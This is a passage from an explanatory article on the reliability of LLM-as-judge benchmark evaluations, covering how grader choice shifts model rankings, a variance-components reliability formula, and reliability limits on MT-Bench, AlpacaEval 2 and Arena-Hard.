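A researcher who used only the judge would report that A is better at both tasks, by 16 points on fixing bugs and 8 on explaining errors. With only the rubric, A would lead by 4 points on bugs and trail by 12 on explanations. Using the judge for bugs and the rubric for explanations would make the reversal look much larger, with A ahead by 16 and behind by 12. Swapping the two graders would make it disappear, with A ahead by 4 and 8. In the full table, the models' relative scores do change somewhat between tasks, but the choice of grader has more influence on which model seems better.

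The largest real study of this kind crosses models, questions and judges within each benchmark. Anand used 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) and nine judges, and repeated every judgement three times, for a total of about 350,000 judgements. Repeats are needed to separate a judge's random variation from a real preference. At first, 99.8% of them were stored copies of earlier responses rather than new judgements, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

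The reliability of a ranking is the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With n_q questions, n_j judges and n_r repeats, it is

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mq/n_q + V_mj/n_j + V_mqj/(n_q n_j) + V_e/(n_q n_j n_r))

Here V_m is the variance between models, V_mq, V_mj and V_mqj are the variances of its interactions with questions and judges, and V_e is random error. Adding questions shrinks every term below the line except V_m and V_mj/n_j. With one judge, R can therefore never exceed V_m / (V_m + V_mj), however many questions the benchmark has. These are the limits for three sets of questions, all graded with the same rubric and scale:

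| Questions from | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine judges included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, so the right-hand column is the better guide to current practice. A single judge ranked models more reliably on Arena-Hard's questions than on MT-Bench's, although the 95% intervals (0.86 to 0.95 and 0.68 to 0.87) overlap slightly. The limit also depends on how the judges grade, and it rose to 0.986 when Anand had them compare each answer with a baseline model's in both orders.

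The same algebra applies to tasks. If a benchmark covers three kinds of coding task, the variance from the model × task interaction is divided by three, whether each task has 50 questions or 5,000. Adding questions gives a better measurement of the models on those three tasks, but testing whether their ranking holds for coding in general requires more tasks.

A small pilot can show which parts of an evaluation are worth spending more on. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, most of the variance came from differences between questions. On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each nearly halved the standard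 error at nine times the cost. Running every combination of prompt, judge and repeat cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

This design needs some tasks that several graders can mark, because not every grader can mark every task. Unit tests, for example, can't grade an explanation. A more serious limitation is that the variances show where graders disagree but not which of them is right. In the invented example, the judge may be too generous to model A or the rubric too harsh.

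To find out whether scores can be compared across tasks, people have to mark a sample of answers from every model on every task. They need to mark each answer only once, because researchers can check every grader against the same marks. With five models and four tasks, a sample of 50 answers from each combination would total 1,000, however many graders the researchers test.
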